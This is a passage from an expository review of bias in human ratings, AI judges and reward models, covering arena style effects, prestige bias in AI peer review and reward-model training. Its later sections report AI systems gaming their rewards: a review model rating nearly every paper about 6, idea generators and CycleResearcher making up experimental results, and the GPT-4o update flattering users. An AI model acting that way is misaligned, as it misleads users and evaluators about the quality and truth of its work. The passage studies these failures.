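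$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f\, \Delta_f\Big)$$

Here β is the general strength of the model that wrote each answer. Δ is the difference between the answers in some feature f, such as the amount of bold text, measured in standard deviations. The coefficient γ measures how strongly that feature goes with winning. As with the WSDM coefficients, each additional standard deviation multiplies the odds of winning by e to the power of γ. For bold text γ is about 0.10, so one more standard deviation of bold text raises the odds by 11 percent. An answer that would have won 50 times in 100 then wins between 52 and 53 times.

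The strength terms matter because popular models may also use more bold text. Without them, the estimate for bold is 29 percent instead of 11. Even the smaller figure isn't necessarily the effect of bold text, since a model may format its answers most carefully when they contain a lot of information.

### Citations that support nothing

Citations make an answer look as if its writer has read the sources. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes on answers from AI models that can search the web. Answers with more citations tended to win (coefficient 0.209, or 23 percent higher odds).

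To test whether citation quality affected people's choices, Miroyan and colleagues used an AI model to compare claims with the cited pages in about 800 conversations. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, while citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

Voters may not simply be counting citations. The "irrelevant" category was broad and included pages on related topics and claims that went slightly beyond their source. Longer answers also have room for more citations of both kinds, and length had a coefficient of 0.334. Citations may also be a sign of better research. One model won 63.9 percent of its comparisons with more search results and 57.6 percent with fewer, and it also cited more sources when it had more results.

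Experiments can isolate the effect of citations on trust. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in its answers. Participants saw zero, one or five citations, and some saw random citations, with links taken from other people's questions. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones, but more than answers with none. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one.

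Participants checked the citations for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any. They had less trust in the answers whose citations they checked, though they may have checked because they already doubted those answers.

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a larger experiment with 4,927 Americans. Reference links made people trust AI search answers more, and it made no difference whether the links were valid. This differs from the result for random citations, perhaps because a made-up reference can look right while a link from someone else's question is obviously off topic.

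### Why researchers voted differently

Researchers seem less swayed by the number of citations. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gathered more than 20,000 votes from researchers on answers to questions about the scientific literature. The number of citations was only weakly associated with their votes (coefficient 0.039). In a sample of 3,000 votes, researchers tended to favor answers with supporting citations (0.155) and disfavor those with irrelevant or contradicting ones (−0.154).

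Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalyzed 12,249 of the SciArena votes. They added 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, a dataset in which annotators with PhD-level training judged answers to research questions. They also separated the number of citations from their diversity, which they measured by entropy:

$$D = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where p is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. Ten citations spread evenly over five sources have a diversity of 2.32. If six of the ten go to one source and the other four sources get one each, diversity falls to 1.77.

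The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changes when each feature increases by one standard deviation. The first two columns convert the coefficients to percentage points, assuming the answer would otherwise win half the time.

| Feature | Search Arena | SciArena | SciArena, reanalyzed by Hou and colleagues | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More citations | +5.2 | +1.0 | −3.5 | −6.5 |
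| More diverse citations | | | +1.8 | +11.7 |
| More supporting citations | +7.2 | +3.9 | | |
| More irrelevant citations | +6.7 | −3.8 (includes contradicting) | | |
| Longer answer | +8.3 | +3.5 | −1.2 (not significant) | +21.4 |

Hou and colleagues conclude that people prefer more diverse citations but fewer overall. This seems to conflict with the SciArena team's finding, in largely the same votes, that more citations have a small positive effect. But Hou and colleagues compare answers with equally diverse citations, equal length and the same amount of unique content. When diversity stays the same, extra citations mostly repeat sources already cited, so the result is better evidence that researchers dislike repeated citations than that they dislike citations in general.

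The ResearchQA figures are less reliable because they come from few comparisons, all between the same two AI models, and the analysis didn't adjust for which model wrote which answer. If annotators preferred one model for some other reason and it also wrote longer answers, their preference would look like a preference for length.

The ResearchQA annotators also penalized mismatches between the citations in the text and the reference list, such as a number with no entry. An increase of one standard deviation in mismatches lowered an answer's chance of winning by 10.1 points. This penalty is sensible, but it doesn't show that annotators checked the sources, because they could see a missing entry without opening any of them.

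Irrelevant citations were associated with winning in Search Arena and with losing in SciArena, which is the sharpest disagreement. The most natural explanation is that the voters differed in expertise. Anyone could vote in Search Arena, while SciArena's first 102 voters had each published at least two papers and received an hour of training.

The tasks differed as well. In SciArena, both models received the same 30 passages from the literature. In Search Arena, an answer might have more citations because the model searched more widely, which would make even poorly matched citations a sign of a better answer. The SciArena analysis also combined irrelevant citations with contradicting ones, unlike the Search Arena analysis.

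No study has given the same answers to both groups, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement comes from expertise. The researchers may not have checked many sources either. A model that misuses a paper may also have misunderstood the question, and an expert could notice that from the answer alone.

### Confident tone

There is less evidence on tone. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that people rely too much on models that sound surer than they should. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers made an AI partner sound less sure during a joint task. When they hedged its wrong contributions and no others, people accepted 34 percent of the wrong ones instead of 59 percent, and acceptance of correct ones barely changed.

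That is how hedging should work, but the researchers already knew which contributions were wrong. When the AI partner instead hedged according to its own uncertainty, it flagged 29 wrong contributions and 13 correct ones, and acceptance of the wrong ones did not fall significantly. With so few errors, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

Li and Aral found that coloring parts of an answer to show the model's confidence made people trust it less, whether that confidence was high or low. Perhaps any mention of confidence reminds readers that the answer could be wrong. If so, raters who can't check the facts will tend to reward a model for not expressing uncertainty. But both experiments measured trust in or acceptance of what an AI had written, and people may react differently when they see a hedged answer next to a confident one.

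### Length and formatting

Citations and a confident tone imitate standing. They suggest that the writer has read the literature or knows the subject, and they are worth something only if that is true. A clear heading helps readers find what they need no matter who wrote the answer, so some reward for it is reasonable. Ding's experiment shows how to recognize an imitation of standing. Its random citations looked like evidence but weren't, and people still trusted the answers more.

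Length belongs partly to both groups, because a long answer can be more useful or just look more knowledgeable. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length carried more weight in people's ratings of AI responses than any other feature. In the same study, 24 percent of participants asked at least once for a longer or more detailed response, while only 7 percent ever asked for a shorter one. Participants who asked for shorter responses more often also gave length less weight, so their ratings, at least, partly reflected what they wanted.

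People can still prefer answers that are worse for them. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared answers to clinical cases and found that the preferred ones were longer and tended to be weaker on the qualities that matter most for safety.

The most recent figures on formatting come from the Compar:IA votes. The table shows how much an answer's odds of winning rise with a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature, and how these estimates change as Zilinskas and colleagues add other features to the analysis.

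| Feature | Alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

The estimates shrink because these features tend to occur together. Long answers have more headings, lists and bold text, so a feature tested alone gets credit for the others. In the last column, lists no longer have a significant effect. Length raises the odds by 8.3 percent overall in that analysis, but by 44.6 percent among shorter answers and 6.3 percent among longer ones.

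The largest positive estimate was for varied vocabulary, a feature few voters would notice. It was measured as the share of different words within each stretch of 50, and answers with more variety had 16.8 percent higher odds of winning. This feature is hard to assign to a group, because varied words may make an answer sound educated or may appear because the answer is more specific.

Bold text raised an answer's odds of winning by 15.8 percent when people voted after one question but by only 3.1 percent when they voted after several, while the effect of vocabulary hardly changed. Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that visible structure may matter less once voters have seen more of what each model can do. This is plausible, but the difference could also arise because users who choose to continue have different questions or habits.

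Arena operators can subtract the estimated effects of such features from their rankings. On Compar:IA, the full adjustment moves 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. The adjusted ranking has a correlation of 0.64 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of what models can do, compared with 0.72 for the original ranking. The difference is not statistically significant, and the tests don't measure how helpful an explanation is. But if these features were pure bias, removing their effects should have raised the correlation, so the result doesn't support the idea that removing style leaves only quality.

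The SciArena team simply removed the formatting before anyone voted. This prevents bold text from influencing votes, but it also removes any real help that bold text gives readers. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend a swap test of formatting, which would measure the effect directly.

### Human and AI labels

Voters on these sites know that both answers come from AI. When people compare human work with AI work, a label saying who made each one can affect their judgment. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) summarizes many experiments in which people rated the same painting or piece of music lower when told that a machine had made it. Similarly, Li and Aral found that people trusted identical search results less when they believed that AI had generated them.

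Haverals and Martin (2025) tested this with literature in *The human-authorship halo*. Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* tells one trivial story in 99 styles, and they had GPT-4 rewrite the story in 30 of them. Then 556 people read pairs of passages and chose the one that better matched the intended style.

| Labels | Chose the AI passage |
|---|---|
| None | 55.3% |
| Correct | 47.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% |

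Swapping the labels changed the AI passages' share by 13.7 percentage points. But the human label also named Queneau and his translator, while the AI label named GPT-4, so some of the difference may come from Queneau's fame. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with neutral labels, but only with AI judges.

The labels had no such effect on an exercise that banned the letter "e". GPT-4's version broke the rule nine times. People chose it in 12 of 31 cases when it was labeled correctly and in 6 of 33 when it was labeled as Queneau's. The samples are small, but a label would plausibly matter less when readers can check the work against a rule.

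Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found no reliable penalty for crediting short fiction to an AI. Each of 254 participants read one AI-written story of about 200 words. On a 7-point scale, the average rating was 4.72 when the story was credited to "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer", 4.52 when it was credited to Claude, and 4.37 when no author was named.

The difference of 0.20 points between the human and AI labels was not statistically significant. Its 95 percent interval, calculated from the reported averages and their spread, runs from about −0.2 to 0.6, so a moderate penalty remains possible. This result doesn't really contradict Haverals and Martin's. Their readers saw both labels side by side and had to choose, and even a slight preference can decide a choice between two similar passages.

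The labels did change how long readers thought the story had taken to write. The typical guess was 148 minutes for the human and 6 for the AI. Readers who guessed longer times also enjoyed the story more, although enjoying it may have led them to guess longer times. Readers with a low opinion of AI were more willing to recommend the story when it had a human label.

Developers who collect comparisons between human and AI writing should hide authorship labels from raters, or a reward model could learn to favor whatever makes a text look human.

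## Controlled tests of reward models and AI judges

Huber and colleagues could ask each reviewer to judge the laureate's paper only once, because anyone who had read it under one name would have recognized it under another. An AI judge keeps no memory between sessions, so researchers can run a swap test by showing it the same paper thousands of times and changing only the name.

Some effects are so small that researchers need many repetitions to detect them. Suppose a less prestigious university raises the chance of rejection from 6.7 to 7.2 percent. Researchers would need around 40,000 verdicts for each kind of university to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference. No journal could get that many reviews of a few papers from people, but an AI judge can supply them cheaply.

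### Ten papers, forty names and four universities

Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, collected 402,500 responses from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024. They took ten recent articles from *PNAS*, a leading multidisciplinary journal, and invented 40 authors whose names suggested different genders and ethnic groups. They paired each name with two elite universities and two less prestigious ones nearby. The model answered five questions 50 times each for every combination of paper, name and university, giving 400,000 responses. The other 2,500 responses were about the same papers with no author named.

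The model played an editor, who scored the paper and decided whether to reject it without review, and a reviewer, who scored it, commented and recommended whether to reject it. A less prestigious university lowered the editor's quality score by 1.0 percent and the reviewer's by 0.6 percent, which is at most one point on a scale that ends at 100. The editor's scores were lower in every field, by 0.5 percent in the physical sciences, 1.1 percent in the biological sciences and 1.7 percent in the social sciences. All three differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The reviewer's scores were also lower, but among individual fields only the difference in the physical sciences remained significant after correction.

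The effect on rejection was small and statistically weak. The reviewer recommended rejection 7.2 percent of the time for the less prestigious universities and 6.7 percent for the more prestigious ones (p = 0.045), and no single field showed a significant effect. That difference multiplies the odds of rejection by 1.08, which would raise a 50 percent chance of rejection to only 52 percent.

The AI editor rejected 10 percent of the submissions, but none in the physical or social sciences. The rate hardly changed with the author, which suggests that the model rejected one of the biology papers almost every time. All the articles had passed peer review at a selective journal, so most were too strong for the author's name to change the decision. Howell and colleagues expect larger effects on weaker manuscripts.

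They also report that showing any author's name made the reviewer more lenient. It recommended rejection for 8.2 percent of manuscripts without a name and about 6.7 percent of those with one. But this difference may be due to chance, because the 8.2 percent figure comes from only 500 responses and has a margin of error of roughly two percentage points.

Gender and ethnicity had very small effects on average. One combined effect, between gender and university prestige, remained significant after correction. Women's rejection rate relative to men's was about 1.6 percentage points higher at the less prestigious universities than at the elite ones.

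The large number of responses makes these estimates precise, but only for the ten papers, four universities and one old model tested. They give little indication of how much the effect would vary with other papers or universities. A stated reputation also raised the scores that four of the five newer models gave in the simulated reviews of ICLR 2026 papers.

### When the judge already knows the author

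An AI judge can sometimes identify a paper's authors even after their names are removed. Before the experiment, GPT-4o-mini correctly named who wrote six of the ten papers, although *PNAS* had published them after the model's training data ended. Howell and colleagues found that the training data already contained titles and authors' names, particularly for papers that had received media attention, so they altered the titles and abstracts until the model no longer recognized the papers.

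Human reviewers rarely face this kind of identity leak to the same extent. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) uses ICLR 2026 submissions that are newer than the training data of its two AI reviewers. That helps reduce the leak, but the *PNAS* papers show that a recent publication date is not enough if an earlier version was already online.

Howell and colleagues also looked for associations that might explain the bias by having another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-nano, write 8,000 imaginary CVs for the same names and universities. The CVs for researchers at elite universities listed more publications and citations, and far more often included tenure, although tenure is actually more common at less research-intensive institutions. This shows that language models can absorb a distorted picture of academic prestige, but the model that wrote the CVs was not the one that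 judged the papers.

### Famous economists and long publication records

In *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) ran a swap test on 330 economics papers with four models: GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma 3 and LLaMA 3.3. They submitted each paper under 20 names, half prominent economists and half invented, and separately under six universities. Including one anonymous version, each paper had 27 versions, for a total of 8,910 ratings.

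According to the abstract, every model except Claude rated papers from top male economists and elite institutions higher than the same papers without names. But according to the introduction, all four models favored prominent institutions, and three favored well-known authors. It is therefore unclear whether Claude favored elite institutions, though the evidence that the other three did is consistent.

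The content of the papers also affected these judges' ratings. When Pataranutaporn and colleagues removed the names from 1,000 published papers, all four models tended to give higher ratings to those from higher-ranked journals. But the models also gave high ratings too readily. LLaMA's average rating was 5.72 out of 6, where 6 meant "accept as is". After an adjustment for length, fake papers written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes scored about a point higher than articles from the 25 top-ranked journals in the sample. The fake papers were far shorter than the real ones, so this comparison depends heavily on the adjustment.

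*Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models from 2024 and early 2025 on 252 ICLR 2025 submissions, half accepted and half rejected. All nine models favored a group of eight highly ranked universities over a group of eight lower-ranked ones. Some written reviews gave the affiliation as a reason, with remarks such as "The authors are from CMU, so that's a good sign."

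The author's personal record mattered more often than the university. Every model gave a higher rating to an author with 100 publications at top venues than to one with none in at least 20 percent of comparisons, and rarely did the reverse. Models rated authors from highly ranked universities higher in 2 to 27 percent of comparisons, and most of the rest were ties. Personal fame also had a far larger effect in Huber's experiment than a university's name had in Nielsen's.

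The results for gender were mixed. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite tended to favor male names, while GPT-4o mini tended to favor female ones.

### A bias that rounding can hide

Most of those ties appeared because the models gave whole-number ratings. A language model doesn't choose a rating directly. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word, part of a word or number) and then outputs one. Macharla Vasu and colleagues used these probabilities to calculate an expected rating:

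$$\bar r = \sum_i r_i\, P(r_i)$$

If a model assigns a 70 percent probability to a rating of 6 and 30 percent to a rating of 7, the expected rating is 6.30. If naming a more famous university changes the probabilities to 65 and 35 percent, the expected rating rises to 6.35. The most probable rating is still 6, so the stated ratings are tied.

For accepted papers, Ministral 8B gave the highly ranked university a higher stated rating in only 4.3 percent of comparisons, but a higher expected rating in 68.6 percent. Macharla Vasu and colleagues suggest that training meant to make models behave better may have hidden the bias without removing it, but their figures may have a simpler explanation.

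| Model | Stated ratings that differed | Of these, favored the highly ranked university | Expected ratings that differed | Of these, favored the highly ranked university |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 6% | 74% | 95% | 72% |
| Mistral Small | 20% | 72% | 95% | 69% |
| QwQ 32B | 33% | 70% | 79% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3% | 61% | 85% | 67% |

When ratings differed, they favored the highly ranked university about as often on either measure. The expected ratings differed mainly in having fewer ties, which happens when ratings aren't rounded. To show that training masked the bias, researchers would need to compare the same model before and after that training.

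The percentages count even a gap of 0.01 points as a win, so they don't show that the bias is large. But if a developer used expected ratings as the reward, the policy would get a small bonus for prestige on most papers. With stated ratings, it would usually get none.

### What reward models prefer

Reward models usually don't see an author's name, so swap tests on them mostly change something in the text. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five publicly available reward models, four of them near the top of a standard ranking.

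The first test compared wrong answers to school math problems with two kinds of correct answer, one of about 170 words and one padded to about 480. The oldest model did no better than chance when the correct answer was the shorter one, but it strongly preferred the padded correct answers to the wrong ones. Several newer models were instead more likely to choose a wrong answer when the correct one was padded. Their developers had tried to remove a preference for long answers and seem to have overcorrected.

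All five models also penalized hedging. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers, and the models then chose the correct answer 22.6 percent less often on average. When two wrong answers differed only in the hedge, the models preferred the one without it. These tests measure the reward models and not the raters, but they show that a policy trained on such a reward would be rewarded for sounding sure, whether or not people prefer confident answers.

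Reward models also sometimes favored agreement with the user when the user was wrong. Fein and colleagues took questions that each model could answer correctly and added a wrong answer suggested by the user. The models scored agreement with the user higher in 24 to 63 percent of cases. A linear correction reduced the biases from length, hedging and the position of an answer in a list, but it could not remove the bias toward agreement without other drawbacks.

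### Recognizing the writer by style

A reward model's scores can vary with the writer's identity even when no name is given. Fein and colleagues measured how typical an answer was of one language model by comparing the probability that model assigned to the text with the probabilities several others assigned. For each reward model, they tested whether more typical answers got higher rewards. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in magnitude, but some for individual language models were between 0.2 and 0.4 in magnitude, whether positive or negative.

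Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, studied the same problem by training 25 copies of a small reward model on overlapping parts of a dataset. Each comparison was in the training data of 20 copies and absent from the other five. They defined memorization as

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{comparison in training data}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{comparison held out})$$

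If the copies trained on a comparison gave the person's choice a 90 percent probability and the copies trained without it gave 40 percent, the difference is 0.5. The copies trained on it must have learned something that didn't follow from the other comparisons.

In PRISM, a dataset with answers from 21 language models, the identity of the model that wrote each answer was one of the strongest predictors of the reward models' results. Verhoeven and colleagues call it the strongest in one place but elsewhere rank it below how strongly the person preferred one answer. The reward models were never given the identities, so they must have relied on style to learn that some models' answers usually win. They often misjudged unseen comparisons in which a model that usually loses had written the better answer, and they could get such comparisons right in training only by memorizing them.

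This closely resembles statistical discrimination. The reward models favored roughly the same writers as people did, and those writers may well have produced better answers on average. But a strong answer from a usually weak model gets too low a score, like an excellent paper from a newcomer. Hiding the names when collecting votes can't prevent this, because the reward model picks up features of the text that identify the writer.

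The results are associations, so they don't prove that style caused the errors. The main experiments also used a reward model with only a billion parameters, although a reduced version of the experiments with a larger model from the same family led to the same conclusions.

### Ratings or pretraining text?

A reward model starts as a language model already trained on an enormous amount of text (pretraining). Its biases can come from that text or from the ratings developers add later. Elle's survey test could not separate these two sources, but experiments can by changing one and keeping the other fixed.

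Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, varied the language model on which a reward model is built. Earlier work had used two reward models, trained by the same developer on the same preference data, to score answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama to variations of "Freedom".

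Christian and colleagues found the same kind of difference across ten leading reward models, using established lists of words about individual achievement and about relationships. Llama and Gemma already differed in this way before they were made into reward models. The team then trained new reward models from both, with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. In these experiments, training on about 100,000 comparisons largely overcame the difference between Llama and Gemma, but a reward model built on Qwen, a Chinese model, still differed from both after that many.

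Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, found a case where the ratings mattered more. They added "I am a woman." to the start of one copy of an answer and "I am a man." to the start of another, then checked which copy a reward model preferred. Their main data came from Reddit forums, where the answer with more upvotes counted as the preferred one. One reward model trained on legal advice chose the "woman" copy over the "man" copy about 90 percent of the time, and over a copy with no introduction 99 percent of the time. When a worse answer began with "I am a woman." and the better one had no introduction, accuracy fell by 18 percentage points.

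Before training, the language models each had their own preferences among such introductions. After training on the Reddit data, they all preferred the woman's, and they mostly preferred "I am black." to the other racial introductions. After training on Anthropic's data, in which machines had written the answers, answers without an introduction usually won. This suggests that the preference came from the data. However, Kumar and colleagues had to measure the untrained models by asking them which answer was better, so the measurements before and after training aren't strictly comparable. The preference may also be partly for answers that sound personal, because after training on Reddit, any introduction usually beat none.

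The format experiment by Zhang and colleagues is the clearest demonstration that ratings can create a bias, because it kept the language model fixed and changed a known part of the data. The bias appeared when the changed share of the data was even smaller than the 0.7 percent described earlier.

| Biased pairs added, as a share of the data | Chose the version with a list | Chose the version with bold type |
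|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |
| 1.40% | 79.5% | |

The dataset had at most 71,600 pairs, so about 100 pairs (0.14 percent) were enough to create most of the bias toward lists. A few raters with the same habit could plausibly create a similar bias with a hundred comparisons.

In the first row, Zhang and colleagues had removed every example with bold type, yet the reward model still preferred it 57.5 percent of the time. The preference may have come from the original language model's pretraining. But they tested only 200 pairs, so 57.5 percent is barely distinguishable from 50.

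### Why 100 comparisons can matter more than 77,000

Zhang's 100 added comparisons created a bias toward lists, while Christian and colleagues' main dataset of about 77,000 did not erase the difference between Llama and Gemma. This is possible because all of Zhang's added pairs differed only in the feature under test, whereas few ordinary comparisons reveal whether people value freedom more than love.

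As a rough model, let n be the number of comparisons that provide evidence about a cue, and m the number needed to match the influence of pretraining. The reward model's bias is then a weighted average:

$$b = \frac{n\,b_{\text{ratings}} + m\,b_{\text{pretraining}}}{n + m}$$

Suppose that raters don't care about a cue, pretraining creates a 0.4-point bias toward it, and m = 500. If only 1 percent of 77,000 comparisons provide evidence about the cue, n is 770 and a bias of 0.16 points remains. If all 77,000 do, the remaining bias is less than 0.01 points. The model is too simple to predict real training runs, but it shows why a dataset's total size can be misleading.

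Datasets of expert judgments are usually much smaller. Xin and colleagues trained a reward model for research ideas on 19,670 pairs, few of which would separate prestigious-sounding jargon from the merit of the idea. A reward model could therefore keep a preference for prestige that it learned in pretraining, even if the experts had none. This remains a prediction, because the experiments on reward models described here did not vary academic prestige. To test it, researchers could train several language models on ratings collected with authors' names shown and hidden, and compare their scores for the same manuscripts.

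The two sources also mix when an AI judge supplies the ratings. In swap tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with links or emoji about 87 percent of the time. They did not find these preferences in the human preference data. A reward model trained on GPT-4 Turbo's choices could learn these preferences even if it had not picked them up in pretraining.

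## What models trained on such judgments learn to exploit

Expert ratings are scarce, but scientists produce millions of citations in their ordinary work. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong and colleagues used citations to build 720,341 training pairs from a pool of 2.1 million papers. Each pair contains two papers from the same subfield, published at about the same time, and the one with more citations counts as better. The gap had to be at least 8 citations and at least 30 percent of the more-cited paper's count.

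This matching removes the advantages of older papers and busier fields, but not the advantage of having a famous author. The papers by Lewontin and Hubby, with 525 and 310 citations, would meet both thresholds, because the lead of 215 is 41 percent of 525. The label would mark Lewontin's paper as better even if its lead came from his fame.

### A judge that predicts citations

Tong and colleagues used the pairs to train a reward model called Scientific Judge. Given the titles, abstracts and publication dates of two papers, it writes out its reasoning and predicts which has more citations. In training, it receives a reward of 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one.

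The table shows the accuracy of the best version. A pick counts only if the model chooses correctly with the papers in either order, so random guessing would score about 25 percent.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers from the training period | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Citations, biology preprints | 65.0% | 70.6% |
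| ICLR review scores | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |

Accuracy still rose from 69.6 to 81.4 percent on 194 pairs that appeared after the underlying language model was released, so the model's memory of which papers became famous can't explain the improvement.

The result for review scores is less impressive than it looks because Tong and colleagues used only papers from the top and bottom tenth of each year's ratings. The typical gap within a pair was 6.1 points on a 10-point scale. A model that can tell an excellent paper from a terrible one may still be bad at close calls, where an author's name changes the most verdicts.

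The online attention score combines mentions in the news, on social media, in policy documents and elsewhere. A model would do well on this test whether it recognized good science or had learned what people like to talk about.

### What the author control rules out

The judge never sees authors' names, but it might infer them. Tong and colleagues tested whether it had only learned to recognize well-known people and places. They made 541 pairs of papers, matching each pair by computer science professor, subfield and quarter of the year, with one paper having at least twice as many citations as the other. They also made 245 pairs with closely matched topics. Citation training raised the accuracy of the two judges they tested by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points on these two sets.

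This rules out the simplest worry, since a judge that had learned only which professors and universities are famous would not have improved on the 541 pairs. But it doesn't show that the judge ignores fame when fame differs. In the notation used earlier, with q for quality and c for reputation, the judge compares two papers by

$$r(A) - r(B) = q_A - q_B + b\,(c_A - c_B)$$

If both papers have the same reputation, the last term is zero whatever the value of b. The judge could have a huge bias toward famous laboratories and still pass. (The papers can also have different co-authors, so even this match isn't perfect.)

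One published example suggests that the judge uses reputation. The judge correctly predicted that Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models would get more citations than a paper on an open-source tool for extracting information. It recognized the product's name and listed "Institutional and Brand Influence" among its reasons. Those stated reasons may not have driven its choice, but the example shows that a title can reveal the institution.

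The control also doesn't prevent the judge from learning which topics are becoming popular, because a professor can write a fashionable paper and an unfashionable one in the same quarter. The topic-matched pairs reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. In another example, the judge chose a paper on training language models over one on a formally verified method in a much smaller area. Tong and colleagues praise it for not "overvaluing technical rigor in a niche subfield". The choice correctly predicted citations but is questionable as a judgment of quality, although a paper on a problem that many people have may be more valuable.

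### Training an idea generator against the judge

Tong and colleagues then trained a policy, Scientific Thinker, to propose research ideas. Given a highly cited paper from 2025, it wrote eight follow-up ideas, each as a title and abstract. A small version of the judge compared every pair of ideas, and each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won.

Three other AI models then compared ideas from the larger of two trained policies with ideas from the same policy before training. By majority vote, the trained policy won 81.5 percent of the time. When Tong and colleagues instead used a judge without any citation training as the reward model, the resulting policy won 73.0 percent of the time, so most of the gain over an even split required no citation data. On papers from later in 2025, the two win rates were 83.0 and 70.5 percent.

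Nobody carried out any of the ideas. The three AI evaluators, like the reward model, judged which idea would get more citations, so they may make the same errors. They chose correctly in 84.4 percent of pairs in the citation benchmark, which is good evidence of their accuracy on papers that people wrote, but weaker evidence of their accuracy on text that a policy has optimized to score well with a similar judge.

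The evaluators' reasons aren't reassuring either. One evaluator called a winning idea "better-branded" and, in another case, praised the "trending" methods. The abstracts also report results from experiments that were never run. The policy made up results before training too, because its instructions asked for an ordinary abstract, but a judge that reads only abstracts can't penalize this.

I would expect some of these ideas to be good. The experiment simply can't separate better ideas from ideas that look more citable.

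### Training on review scores

Review scores are a more direct judgment of a paper than citations. Zeng, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewRL*, used them to train a model that reviews papers. An AI judge supplied half of the reward by comparing each review with a reference review. The other half depended mainly on how close the model's rating ŝ came to the average human rating s:

$$R = \exp\left(-\frac{(s - \hat{s})^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

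Here σ sets how quickly the reward falls as the ratings diverge. The reward is highest when ŝ = s, regardless of what influenced s. If a paper deserves a 5 but reviewers gave it 5.5 because they recognized its authors, the model gets a higher reward for answering 5.5 than for answering 5.

Reinforcement learning raised the rank correlation between the model's ratings and human ratings from 0.335 to 0.634 on 472 papers from ICLR 2025. Zeng and colleagues chose these papers to cover the rating scale evenly, so the correlation would probably be lower among ordinary submissions, most of which have similar scores.

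When they skipped the preparatory training on example reviews, the model also learned to exploit the reward by giving nearly every paper about a 6. Many of the human ratings were between 5 and 6, so a model could get a decent reward without distinguishing good papers from bad ones. Training on more papers with extreme ratings helped, but it solved the problem only when combined with the example reviews.

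Later systems use related rewards. *ProReviewer* (2026) rewards a review partly for matching the average human score and partly for technical depth and criticism tied to the paper's content, both rated by an AI judge. *ReviewGuard* replaces the human score with a target based on citations, so that a paper with about 50 citations should get a 10 and one with fewer than 5 should get less than 1. *ReviewGuard* doesn't adjust this target for field, year or venue, so a mediocre paper in a busy field can have a higher target than an excellent paper in a quiet one. Tong's matched pairs largely avoid this problem.

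All three systems train a reviewer, which cannot change the paper it reviews. The opportunity to exploit the ratings arises when someone uses such a reviewer to reward an author. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026) cites CycleResearcher, whose policy made up its experimental results, as an example of this closed loop. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) trains one model to write reviews and another to write authors' replies. Its reward compares the text with a reference rather than measuring whether the reply persuaded anyone, and it penalizes padding and pointless searches. This should leave less room for flattery than a reward for changing the reviewer's mind.

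### Flattery in GPT-4o

An update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, is a clear case of a deployed model that learned to please its judges. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

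The update included a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding the flattery in check. Invented numbers show how a modest change of weights can do this. Suppose that a flattering answer scores 0.3 points lower than an honest one on the main signal and 0.5 points higher on user feedback. With weights of 80 and 20 percent, and then of 60 and 40 percent, flattery changes the total reward by

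$$0.8 \times (-0.3) + 0.2 \times 0.5 = -0.14, \qquad\qquad 0.6 \times (-0.3) + 0.4 \times 0.5 = +0.02$$

Users are no fonder of flattery in the second case than in the first, but the policy now earns more by flattering them.

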